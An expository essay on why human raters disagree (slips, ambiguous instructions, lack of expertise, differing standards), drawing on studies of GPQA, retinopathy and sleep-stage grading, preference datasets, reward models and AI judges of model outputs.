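A short discussion should settle a disagreement about the bat-and-ball puzzle, because anyone can check that a ten-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20 instead of the stated $1.10. But when raters disagree about whether two sentences describe the same boat, knowing more about shipping won't help, and hearing each other's reasons may not either.

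If more knowledgeable raters converge on an answer that someone can check, the earlier disagreement came largely from a lack of competence. If experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons, ambiguity is a more likely explanation, although they may all lack the same piece of knowledge. Checking the answer matters because raters can also converge by giving in to a colleague or by adopting a rule that the instructions left out.

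### Questions that few people can answer

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes identified in retrospect. It reports that skilled non-experts got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so if people know some answers and guess the rest, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

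These questions have right answers, but label counts alone could make them look like matters of opinion. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard and that mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. Two non-experts would then choose the same answer 0.34² + 3 × 0.22² = 26% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.01. Two experts would agree 46% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.28. That is not far above the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found when they asked people for their personal feelings about hateful posts. (Real questions vary in difficulty, which would raise both GPQA figures.)

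Some of the experts' wrong answers may be due to errors in the answer key. But such errors are unlikely to explain why experts outscored non-experts by 31 percentage points, unless the experts share the question writers' misconceptions. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, can't be used to measure this gap because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better.

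### Specialists who look again

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause vision loss, from photographs of the retina on a five-point scale. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The table compares the consensus with the specialists' earlier majority vote on the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade.

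| Consensus grade | Photographs | Majority vote was the same | Majority vote was lower | Majority vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

Discussion changed the grade of 113 photographs (6%), and 97 of the changes were towards more severe disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease (12%), and the individual specialists had missed 18–26%.

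Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel also graded the photographs. Individually, they found 75–76% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with 74–82% for the retina specialists. The specialists did only slightly better, even though they were scored against their own later consensus. The second look and the discussion seem to have mattered more than the specialists' extra training.

Many of the disagreements look like plain mistakes. A specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can resemble signs of disease. Once someone points to a missed spot, the others can see it too. But the study did not independently test the patients' eyes, so "missed" means only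 that the consensus included the spot.

Other disagreements came from the definitions. The scale left unclear whether some photographs with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, and the specialists resolved many of these cases by agreeing on more precise definitions. They had also used different rules for macular edema, a related condition. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, while the study's protocol specified one. The team reassessed these photographs using the one-diameter rule, but Krause and colleagues applied the two-diameter rule to another set of photographs, which they used to tune their software. The agreement on edema therefore came from choosing a rule, and better eyesight or more training could not have produced it.

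*Judgment Sieve* (2023) makes such choices explicit. Its participants discuss a disputed item and then write a guideline for similar items, instead of only judging that one.

### What experts leave unresolved

The retina specialists had to reach a consensus, so their study can't show which disagreements would have lasted. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) allowed experts to stay divided. They put 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three. Each panel labelled every 30-second window of one patient's recording as one of five stages of sleep or waking. The experts then reviewed the disputed windows online, one at a time and under pseudonyms, and cited at least one rule from the guidelines for each label.

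| | Before review | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Windows on which all three agreed | 5,806 (56%) | 8,682 (84%) |
| Windows still in dispute | 4,543 (44%) | 1,667 (16%) |

Discussion left 37% of the disputes unresolved, but each expert had only one turn. The expert who went first saw the others' labels but not their reasons, and could not respond to the reasons that came later. Another round of discussion might have settled more of the disputes.

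A dispute was much more likely to last if only some of the panel cited a particular feature, such as slow brain waves. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that disagreement about features best explains why some disputes persist. But experts had to cite a rule for every label, and the rules for different sleep stages mention different features. Experts who still disagreed about the stage would therefore cite different features almost automatically.

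Panels that mixed more and less experienced technologists disagreed more at first and left more of it unresolved. This might suggest a gap in competence, but the study has only 12 panels to compare on this point, not 10,349 independent cases, because each panel had the same mix of experience for all its windows.

Some of the difficulty probably lies in the labels. A smaller study by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, found that experts often disagreed because one window contained more than one stage. The brain can take minutes to move between stages, and different parts can be in different stages at once. An expert may understand such a window perfectly and still have no good reason to prefer one label.

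### Does discussion lead to the right answer or only to agreement?

People may change their labels because a colleague is persuasive, senior or stubborn. In the smaller sleep study, three technologists discussed 30 disputed windows face to face. They could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached agreement on all 30. The final labels matched two technologists' original labels with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. For the third, kappa was 0.02, which is about what chance would produce.

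When the experts resolved a disagreement about a window, the third technologist was usually the one who gave way. The 2019 paper describes an in-person session, apparently from the same project, in which the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant experts or those who seemed most expert. That was one reason for hiding the experts' identities in the online study. But the third technologist may also have been wrong more often. Some disagreements disappeared once the experts used the same display settings, so social pressure doesn't explain every change. Without an independent record of the true sleep stages, the study can't show whether experts who changed their answers were correcting mistakes or conforming.

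In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers judge whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Official guidelines determined the right answer for 25 of the sentences about places, so the researchers could check accuracy on those. Workers who disagreed discussed the item by text chat in groups of two or three, using pseudonyms. Each worker then privately chose a final label or "irresolvable".

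Individual accuracy on the sentences with known answers rose significantly after discussion. It did not detectably improve among workers who only reconsidered their answers, or among those who saw that others disagreed but had no discussion. If workers had just been following the majority, seeing the other votes should have been enough to change their answers, so exchanging reasons seems to have helped. However, the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers. The accuracy scores also excluded answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable". If workers gave up mainly on items they would have got wrong, part of the improvement came from dropping hard cases.

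Schaekermann and colleagues also argue that their method discouraged groupthink. When two workers disagreed with one, the original majority won about half the time. In the other half, the group either stayed divided or adopted the minority's answer. But the test counts these two outcomes together, so the majority may still have won most of the disputes that ended in agreement. The study also gave workers a financial reason to agree by offering a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer.

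They also found that, among disputes that ended in agreement, groups were less likely to have agreed on the right answer if their members thought the item needed more expertise. People can persuade one another of a wrong answer when none of them has the necessary knowledge.

Agreement after discussion is also weak evidence that an item had only one defensible answer. Groups were no less likely to resolve disputes about sarcasm than disputes about where people lived or died, even though the sarcasm task had no official definition to settle them. Groups left more disputes unresolved when members attributed them to personal taste or unclear definitions. But the workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and some may have been looking for a reason it had failed.

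Other studies suggest that discussion can improve accuracy. *Cicero* (2018) reports that crowd workers were much more accurate on two difficult text tasks when they talked over several turns than when they exchanged arguments only once, as in earlier systems. A longer conversation gives workers a chance to find and correct the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer, which a single round may not reveal.

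Expert discussions can also help people who didn't take part in them. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye care professionals received feedback on their mistakes, and they understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better when they also saw the specialists' discussions. The discussions evidently contained useful knowledge as well as social pressure.

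### Lack of expertise or unclear instructions?

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes an astronomy pilot from August 2026 in which a non-expert disagreed with everyone else, and lack of knowledge, the obvious explanation, may not be the right one. The project tests software that proposes research questions using only papers published before a cutoff date. Raters read abstracts of later papers and decide whether each question was answered, partially addressed, posed by other researchers but left open, or not addressed.

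A non-expert, a professional annotation team and five AI models labelled the same 90 items. The professional team's kappas with the models ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. The non-expert's kappa was 0.17 with the professional team and ranged from −0.03 to 0.10 with the models.

Mao attributes the gap partly to the codebook. A question counts as answered if later evidence "substantially answers" it, but the codebook didn't establish how sceptical a reader should be before accepting that. The non-expert chose "not addressed" for only 9 items, while the professional team chose it for 24. (The paper also says that the non-expert chose "answered" far more often, but it seems to give the same count, 33, for both.)

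This pattern could come from a low threshold for what counts as progress, which is a gap in the instructions, or from an inability to tell when a paper on the right topic fails to address the actual question, which is a gap in expertise. Both would produce the same labels, and with only one non-expert, the study can't distinguish them. The non-expert had also helped create one of the systems under test, although the labels were collected without showing which system had written each question. The models' closer agreement with the professional team doesn't prove that the team was right. The two newest models agreed with each other at 0.60, far more than either agreed with a human.

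An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning both experts and non-experts to use either the vague standard or a precise one. If non-experts using the precise standard agreed with the experts, the instructions were the main problem. If they still missed answers that the experts could demonstrate, the problem was a lack of expertise. Mao proposes a new codebook with fewer labels and checkable conditions, and wants to measure how well humans agree when using it before it is used to score any judge.

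Even experts with clear criteria may lack information about the item. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied physicians who judged whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. On a subset with extra labels, missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01). This may be because physicians can disagree about a treatment, or not know which is best, and still agree that an answer describes the uncertainty properly.

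Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels. This figure measures only whether some physicians accept more answers than others overall, so it doesn't rule out differences in competence. A physician who wrongly accepts ten answers and wrongly rejects ten others would have the same acceptance rate as one who judged all twenty correctly. Such mistakes fall into the 82% of the variance that the model doesn't explain, along with slips and different but defensible readings of the case.

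## What do people disagree about when they judge AI outputs?

The HealthBench physicians checked each answer against a written criterion. Many people who judge AI systems get less guidance and just read two answers and pick the better one. They may disagree about which answer is accurate, which is the right length, or whether the AI should have answered at all.

### Four ways to judge an answer

Most projects use one of four formats:

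- a pairwise preference, where the rater chooses the better of two answers
- a rating scale, where the rater scores each answer, often from 1 to 5
- a rubric, where the rater checks an answer against a list of criteria
- a safety label, where the rater marks an answer as safe or unsafe, or assigns it to a category of harm

The rating format affects agreement even when the raters' opinions stay the same. If two raters find two answers equally good but each has to pick one, they will match about half the time. If they can call it a tie, they will match every time. On a scale, a strict rater might give two answers 2 and 3 while a lenient rater gives them 4 and 5, so their scores differ even though they agree about which answer is better.

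A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrower ones, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts. A safety label can merge several concerns into one, as in DICES, where a "yes" to any question was enough to label a conversation unsafe. Xu and colleagues argue that pairwise choices favour assertive answers and capture less of the variation between people than scales do. They also point out that the major public preference datasets have one rater per item or release only a consensus label, so the data don't show disagreement.

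In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong AI judges matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other (cited in Berlin and Swanda, 2026, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*). Later datasets, with several raters per item, show much more disagreement.

### Why people prefer different answers

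Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously released only combined ones.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Format | Choose an answer or a tie, and say whether the preference is slight or significant | Score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 |
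| Kappa, with larger differences weighted more | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

In this study, preferences diverge if raters disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. About 31% of pairs across the two datasets meet this definition. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, so it overstated how much raters agreed.

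The rating format may partly explain the last two rows. Significant preferences in both directions make up over 60% of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 but under 30% in MultiPref. A rater who scores two answers 3 and 5 counts as having a significant preference, even if they would have called it slight. But the datasets also had different requests and raters.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause. The table gives an example of each cause and its share of the disagreements sampled from each dataset.

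| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one AI describes itself and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | Two regional styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
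| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked how to physically discipline a pet, one AI objects and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capability | Given a garbled sum, one AI gives up and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two replies that push back on a question about why Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
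| Errors in an answer | An AI recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes for the wrong mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Disagreements over safety and over which of two refusals is better appear only in MultiPref, which includes requests from a collection designed to test harmlessness.

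This study doesn't establish that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error, though Xu and colleagues cite it for that claim. It reports that factors such as complexity, length or an unclear request influence over 75% of disagreements, but a rater can also make a mistake on a pair whose answers differ in length. The "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, covers mistakes in the AI's answer, such as invented facts, and no category covers raters who misread an answer or clicked the wrong button.

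Disagreements in the errors category are still relevant to rater competence. The request was for a generator of a multiplicative group, but one answer used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who preferred that answer may not have known enough mathematics to see the problem, or may have seen it and cared more about some other quality.

The researchers inferred the causes of the disagreements by reading the answers, without asking the raters for their reasons. Their agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A rater who skimmed both answers and picked the longer one would look the same as a rater who preferred detail after careful thought. The study shows that most of these pairs gave raters sensible reasons to disagree, but it can't show how many raters chose for those reasons.

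### What happens to split votes in training

AI developers often use preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A common type, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Developers usually train reward models on majority votes, so a pair of answers that split raters 3–1 counts the same as one that went 4–0. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score split pairs differently anyway. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when preferences diverged, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. The researchers describe the treatment of split and agreed pairs as similar, though 1.22 is about a fifth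 smaller than 1.57.

A small difference between a reward model's scores for two answers is a poor sign that people disagree about them, because it also occurs when everyone thinks the answers are equally good. Given a random pair of answers that annotators disagreed on and a random pair they agreed on, the ordinary reward models tested ranked the first pair as more divisive 40–49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

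Their alternative gives each answer an average score and a variance for how much people's opinions differ. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve. Values within half a point of zero mean a tie, and values beyond 1.5 points in either direction mean a significant preference. If the curve for a pair is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters should call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only about 20% should, and about 23% should significantly prefer each answer. A model with one score per answer can't distinguish these two pairs.

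This method ranked split pairs above agreed ones 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another model, which predicts the share of raters who will give each score, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Even 65% is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to reliable detection. The first method predicted individual preferences about as well as the ordinary models, so it captured some of the disagreement without losing much accuracy.

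### How AI judges treat split votes

Many evaluations use an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores the answers of other models. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of the diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed on a winner (73%), but in only 43% of pairs where people agreed on a tie. They argue that a judge should call a tie when people are divided. Whether it should depends on its purpose. Their diverging pairs include 3–1 splits, and a judge meant to predict what most people prefer should name a winner in those.

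The judge's consistent preference for some kinds of answer is a bigger problem. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. A chatbot deliberately designed to be cautious would get a lower score for a choice that many raters support.

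Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general tests of ability. That would make the scores fairer but also remove many of the cases that show when a system refuses or asks for clarification. Developers could report results on those cases separately.

### Can detailed rules produce agreement?

Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, took the opposite approach and tried to write rules that leave raters nothing to disagree about. Röttger and colleagues had shown that detailed guidelines greatly increase agreement on hate speech. For each category of harm, Berlin and Swanda wrote what they call a constitution, which lists required elements, exclusions and worked examples. Their rules are even longer than Röttger and colleagues' guidelines, with over 300 lines for harassment alone. Raters decide separately whether anyone in the conversation intends harm and whether harmful content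 appears.

Four people applied the constitutions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The comparison uses three of these people and three language models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 lacked a unanimous label for intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
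| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, the people were divided on 118 of the 392 conversations, while the models were divided on 33. For harassment, the difference was about two conversations.

Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people chose one label and most of the models chose the other. They found that some of the human raters treated the categories as mutually exclusive. For example, if these raters had put a conversation under financial harm, they didn't also mark it as non-violent crime, although both could apply. Others reacted to alarming words without applying the rules, for instance by flagging a death threat that had no identifiable target.

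The first habit may come more from the task than from the people. The models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so they couldn't make that mistake. Non-violent crime is a broad category that overlaps with several others, so you would expect the habit to cause the most trouble there. Giving people the same separate questions might close much of the gap. Berlin and Swanda think a document this long exceeds what people can hold in working memory, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

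### Are the models right, or do they share habits?

There is some evidence that the models apply the rules as intended. On non-violent crime, GPT-5.4's labels were closer to the human labels when it had the full constitution than when it had any of the shorter definitions.

But the way the constitutions were developed also favours agreement between models. Berlin and Swanda ran several models on other conversations, found where the models disagreed, and had an AI draft changes to the rules for a person to approve. This adapted the text to how language models read, and no similar process adapted it to human readers. HarmBench was not part of the process, though, so the models had not seen the test. Models trained on similar data may also misread the text in the same way, and their agreement would then hide the error. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies for this reason, but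 that can't rule out errors common to all of them.

Their most striking figure, a 57-fold drop in disagreement, also needs careful interpretation. It comes from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when they used a paragraph-long definition, and in 0.4 per 1,000 when they used the constitution. Harassment is rare in WildChat, and the constitution excludes many borderline cases, such as hostility towards an AI or a fictional character. The models may therefore agree mainly because they call almost everything harmless. Kappa would reveal this problem, as it did for the eye specialists and their dogs.

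Even with the full constitutions, the leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found that most came from real ambiguities, where each model cited a different rule from the same document. The study collected only one label per model, definition and conversation, so it doesn't measure whether a model would give the same label again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) finds that AI judges can contradict their own earlier ratings.

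### Experts on code reviews

Experts also disagree about AI outputs, including those on technical subjects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review software changes. Two software engineers and a technical director sorted 60 of one system's comments into those that identified a known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. Pairs of experts gave the same label 48% to 75% of the time.

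An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of the comments. Together, the paper's agreement figures imply that all three experts agreed on 29 comments and split two to one on the other 31, with the same expert in the majority every time. The majority labels were therefore identical to that expert's labels. That expert's standard may have fallen between those of a stricter and a more lenient colleague. The figures also imply that the judge matched the experts on only 17 of the 29 comments where they were unanimous.

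Pereira and colleagues conclude that the judge can justifiably replace an individual expert. Their test compares the judge with each of three experts and gives the judge an allowance because human labels cost more. The judge failed against all three experts with an allowance of 0.2 or less, passed against two at 0.3, and passed against all three at 0.5. The conclusion therefore depends on how much accuracy people are willing to trade for lower cost.

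Three AI judges also rated the same comments from several review systems. They credited one system, based on GPT-5-mini, with finding the known bug in 21%, 23% and 26% of cases, but considered 37%, 75% and 95% of its comments useful. The judges could compare each comment with a description of the known bug, but they had to set their own threshold for "useful".

### Experts on research proposals

Experts have even less to check when they judge a research proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

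Baig and colleagues report that discussing judgements and keeping only those made with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. The confidence filter seems to have mattered a great deal, because agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Among strong-confidence judgements, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but these figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons. One researcher supplied over half of the confident preferences behind the 68%.

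The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label, and other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time. This rate applies to pairs chosen because an expert saw a clear winner, not to proposals in general.

The recorded discussions give a better picture of the causes than label counts could. Baig and colleagues used a language model to help classify the disagreements:

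| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

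Misreadings and gaps in knowledge account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and different expectations or priorities for 44%. When researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, some of them will turn out to be wrong. But if nobody can know yet, a researcher who guesses wrong hasn't necessarily judged the proposal badly.

The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the gold labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. One reason was that the models tended to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A panel of these models could have agreed with one another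 because they shared this tendency.

### Testing an AI judge when several ratings are acceptable

To test an AI judge, evaluators usually collect human ratings, reduce them to one gold label per item, and count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this can favour the wrong judge. The problem arises when a rater would accept more than one rating of an item as reasonable. This is the "rating indeterminacy" in the title of a later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two causes: an instruction may lack context, or a concept such as "stereotype" may have no precise definition.

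Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater picks one option, from a response set, in which the rater picks every option that seems reasonable. In an invented example that shows why the difference matters, people and two AI judges rate whether a comment is toxic. Each AI judge is asked many times, and its share for an option is how often it picks that option.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" if forced |
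|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Judge 1 finds the same ratings reasonable as people do. But when both options seem reasonable, people choose "toxic" three-quarters of the time and judge 1 only a quarter of the time. With forced choices, judge 1 therefore looks wrong, while judge 2 looks perfect. Suppose a platform removes any comment that at least two-thirds of people think could reasonably be called toxic. In the people's response sets that share is 70%, so the comment should be removed. Judge 1 also puts the share at 70%, but judge 2 puts it at 60% and would leave the comment up.

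The researchers describe the process with a formula:

forced choices = F × (E × response sets)

"Response sets" means the shares of raters who would stand by each set of options after careful thought. Table E gives the probability that a slip turns one set into another, and table F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each option. In the example there are no slips, so the share of people who choose "toxic" is 30% + 0.75 × 40% = 60%.

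In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. This correction is hard to apply to existing data because most projects collect only forced choices, and very different response sets can produce the same forced choices, as with the people and judge 2. Evaluators therefore need to collect some response sets or assume something about how people choose. The model also depends on the doubtful assumption that every rater is equally prone to slips.

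A simpler remedy is to add a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both answers seem reasonable. That would separate raters who are torn from those who firmly disagree, but it would still rely on each rater's sense of what is reasonable, which can be inconsistent, as on VariErr's item about Tommy.

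## What can low agreement on AI outputs show about rater competence?

People often treat low agreement as a sign that the raters couldn't do the task well. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 assistant responses. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32 between one worker's scores and the mean of the others', but 0.58 between the human mean and the scores from o3, the OpenAI model used as the judge. The paper counts this in favour of the AI judge and suggests that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

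The workers may have made mistakes, but the figures could look much the same if they were all competent and had different standards. A group's mean rating is closer to the group's ratings overall than most members' ratings are. A model that predicts the mean can therefore match the group better than a typical member does, even when nobody has made a mistake.

### Four crowds with the same kappa

Suppose a company asks raters to mark a chatbot's answers to health questions as safe or unsafe. Five people from a large pool, chosen at random, judge each answer. Half of all the labels are "safe", so two raters would match half the time by chance. In fact they match 68% of the time, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. At least four very different crowds could produce this result:

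- A, slips: Every answer has one right label, and every rater finds it 80% of the time. Two raters match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.
- B, two readings: 36% of the answers are clear, and everyone labels them correctly. The other 64% give accurate doses of prescription drugs, which are safe for the patient who asked but could harm someone else. The instructions don't specify whom to consider. Half the raters think of the patient, half think of any possible reader, and they always stick to their reading. They match on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the answers.
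- C, guesses: The same 36% are clear, but the other 64% depend on drug interactions that the raters know nothing about. Each of these answers has one right label, and the raters guess.
- D, a misconception: The same 36% are clear, and the other 64% are about antibiotics for viral infections. Half the raters know that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The other half firmly believe that they do, and mislabel every one of these answers.

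| | A: slips | B: two readings | C: guesses | D: misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Votes split 5–0 | 33% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Votes split 4–1 | 42% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Votes split 3–2 | 26% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Same label on a retest | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Individual labels that are right or defensible | 80% | 100% | 68% | 68% |
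| Majority labels that are right or defensible | 94% | 100% | 68% | 68% |

Crowds that disagree because of slips produce more 4–1 votes than 3–2 votes, while the other crowds produce more 3–2 votes. About fifty answers would usually be enough to see this difference, but telling 33% unanimity from 40% would take several hundred. The pattern is less clear in real data because slips are more common on some answers than on others.

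Having raters label the same items again shows which groups change their labels. It can't distinguish guessers from competent raters who are torn between two readings, since both will often change their answers.

If the same people judge many answers, the crowds with two readings or a misconception also divide into camps. Members of one camp always agree with each other, but they agree with the other camp only on the 36% of answers that are clear. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) uses cultural consensus theory, which can be used to look for such camps. Like *NUTMEG*, it lets each camp have its own correct answers, so it would also treat the belief that antibiotics work for flu as correct for the camp that holds it.

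Counting labels is not enough to tell whether raters disagree because an item has two valid readings or because some raters have a misconception. In the table, the columns for B and D differ only in the last two rows, and filling in those rows requires knowing which labels are defensible.

### Checked answers and examined reasons

An answer key can supply that knowledge, but only if it accepts every defensible label. Suppose whoever wrote the key for the prescription doses was thinking of the patient. Raters who considered other readers would then match the key on only 36% of the answers, and the crowd's average would be 68%, the same as for the crowd with the misconception. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that disagreement can be read as misclassification once there is a reference standard. In its own results on whether an AI agent had complied with a policy, all four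 automatic evaluators matched the human labels less often than a rule that always answered "compliant". But the human annotators also found policy compliance hard to judge, so some of the mismatch may come from the reference labels.

When there is no good answer key, the raters' reasons can help in judging their competence. If a rater's reason is "A child could find this dose and take it", there may be a gap in the instructions. The reason "Antibiotics kill the flu virus" is false, however many raters believe it. Reviewers can also often reject a label without knowing the right one. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photo of a tree labelled as a strawberry, which is wrong even if nobody can name the tree's species.

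If every item has exactly one right label, disagreement alone limits how accurate the raters can be, and how inaccurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, while complete agreement doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. Two raters in the example disagree on 32% of the answers. Exactly one of them is right on each of these, which adds 16 percentage points to their average accuracy. On the other 68%, both are right or both are wrong, so their average accuracy must be between 16% and 84%.

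So a kappa of 0.36 does show that the raters are not near-perfect on average, provided that each answer has one right label.

### Do real mistakes behave like slips?

If slips explain the disagreement, a majority of five raters would be right 94% of the time, which makes this the most comfortable explanation for a company. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports results that can be used to test it. The study, done at Google DeepMind, had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and compared their ratings with gold labels from high-quality raters.

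Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If all the sentences were equally hard and the mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of five ratings would have been right about 90% of the time. It was right 80.6% of the time, so voting produced only a little over a third of the expected gain. Many mistakes must have fallen on the same sentences, as they would if raters were guessing or shared a misconception.

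Some of the disagreement with the gold labels could come from how the researchers scored responses rather than from failed fact-checking. Raters could choose "doesn't require attribution", for example, and the researchers counted that as a judgement that the sentence was inaccurate.

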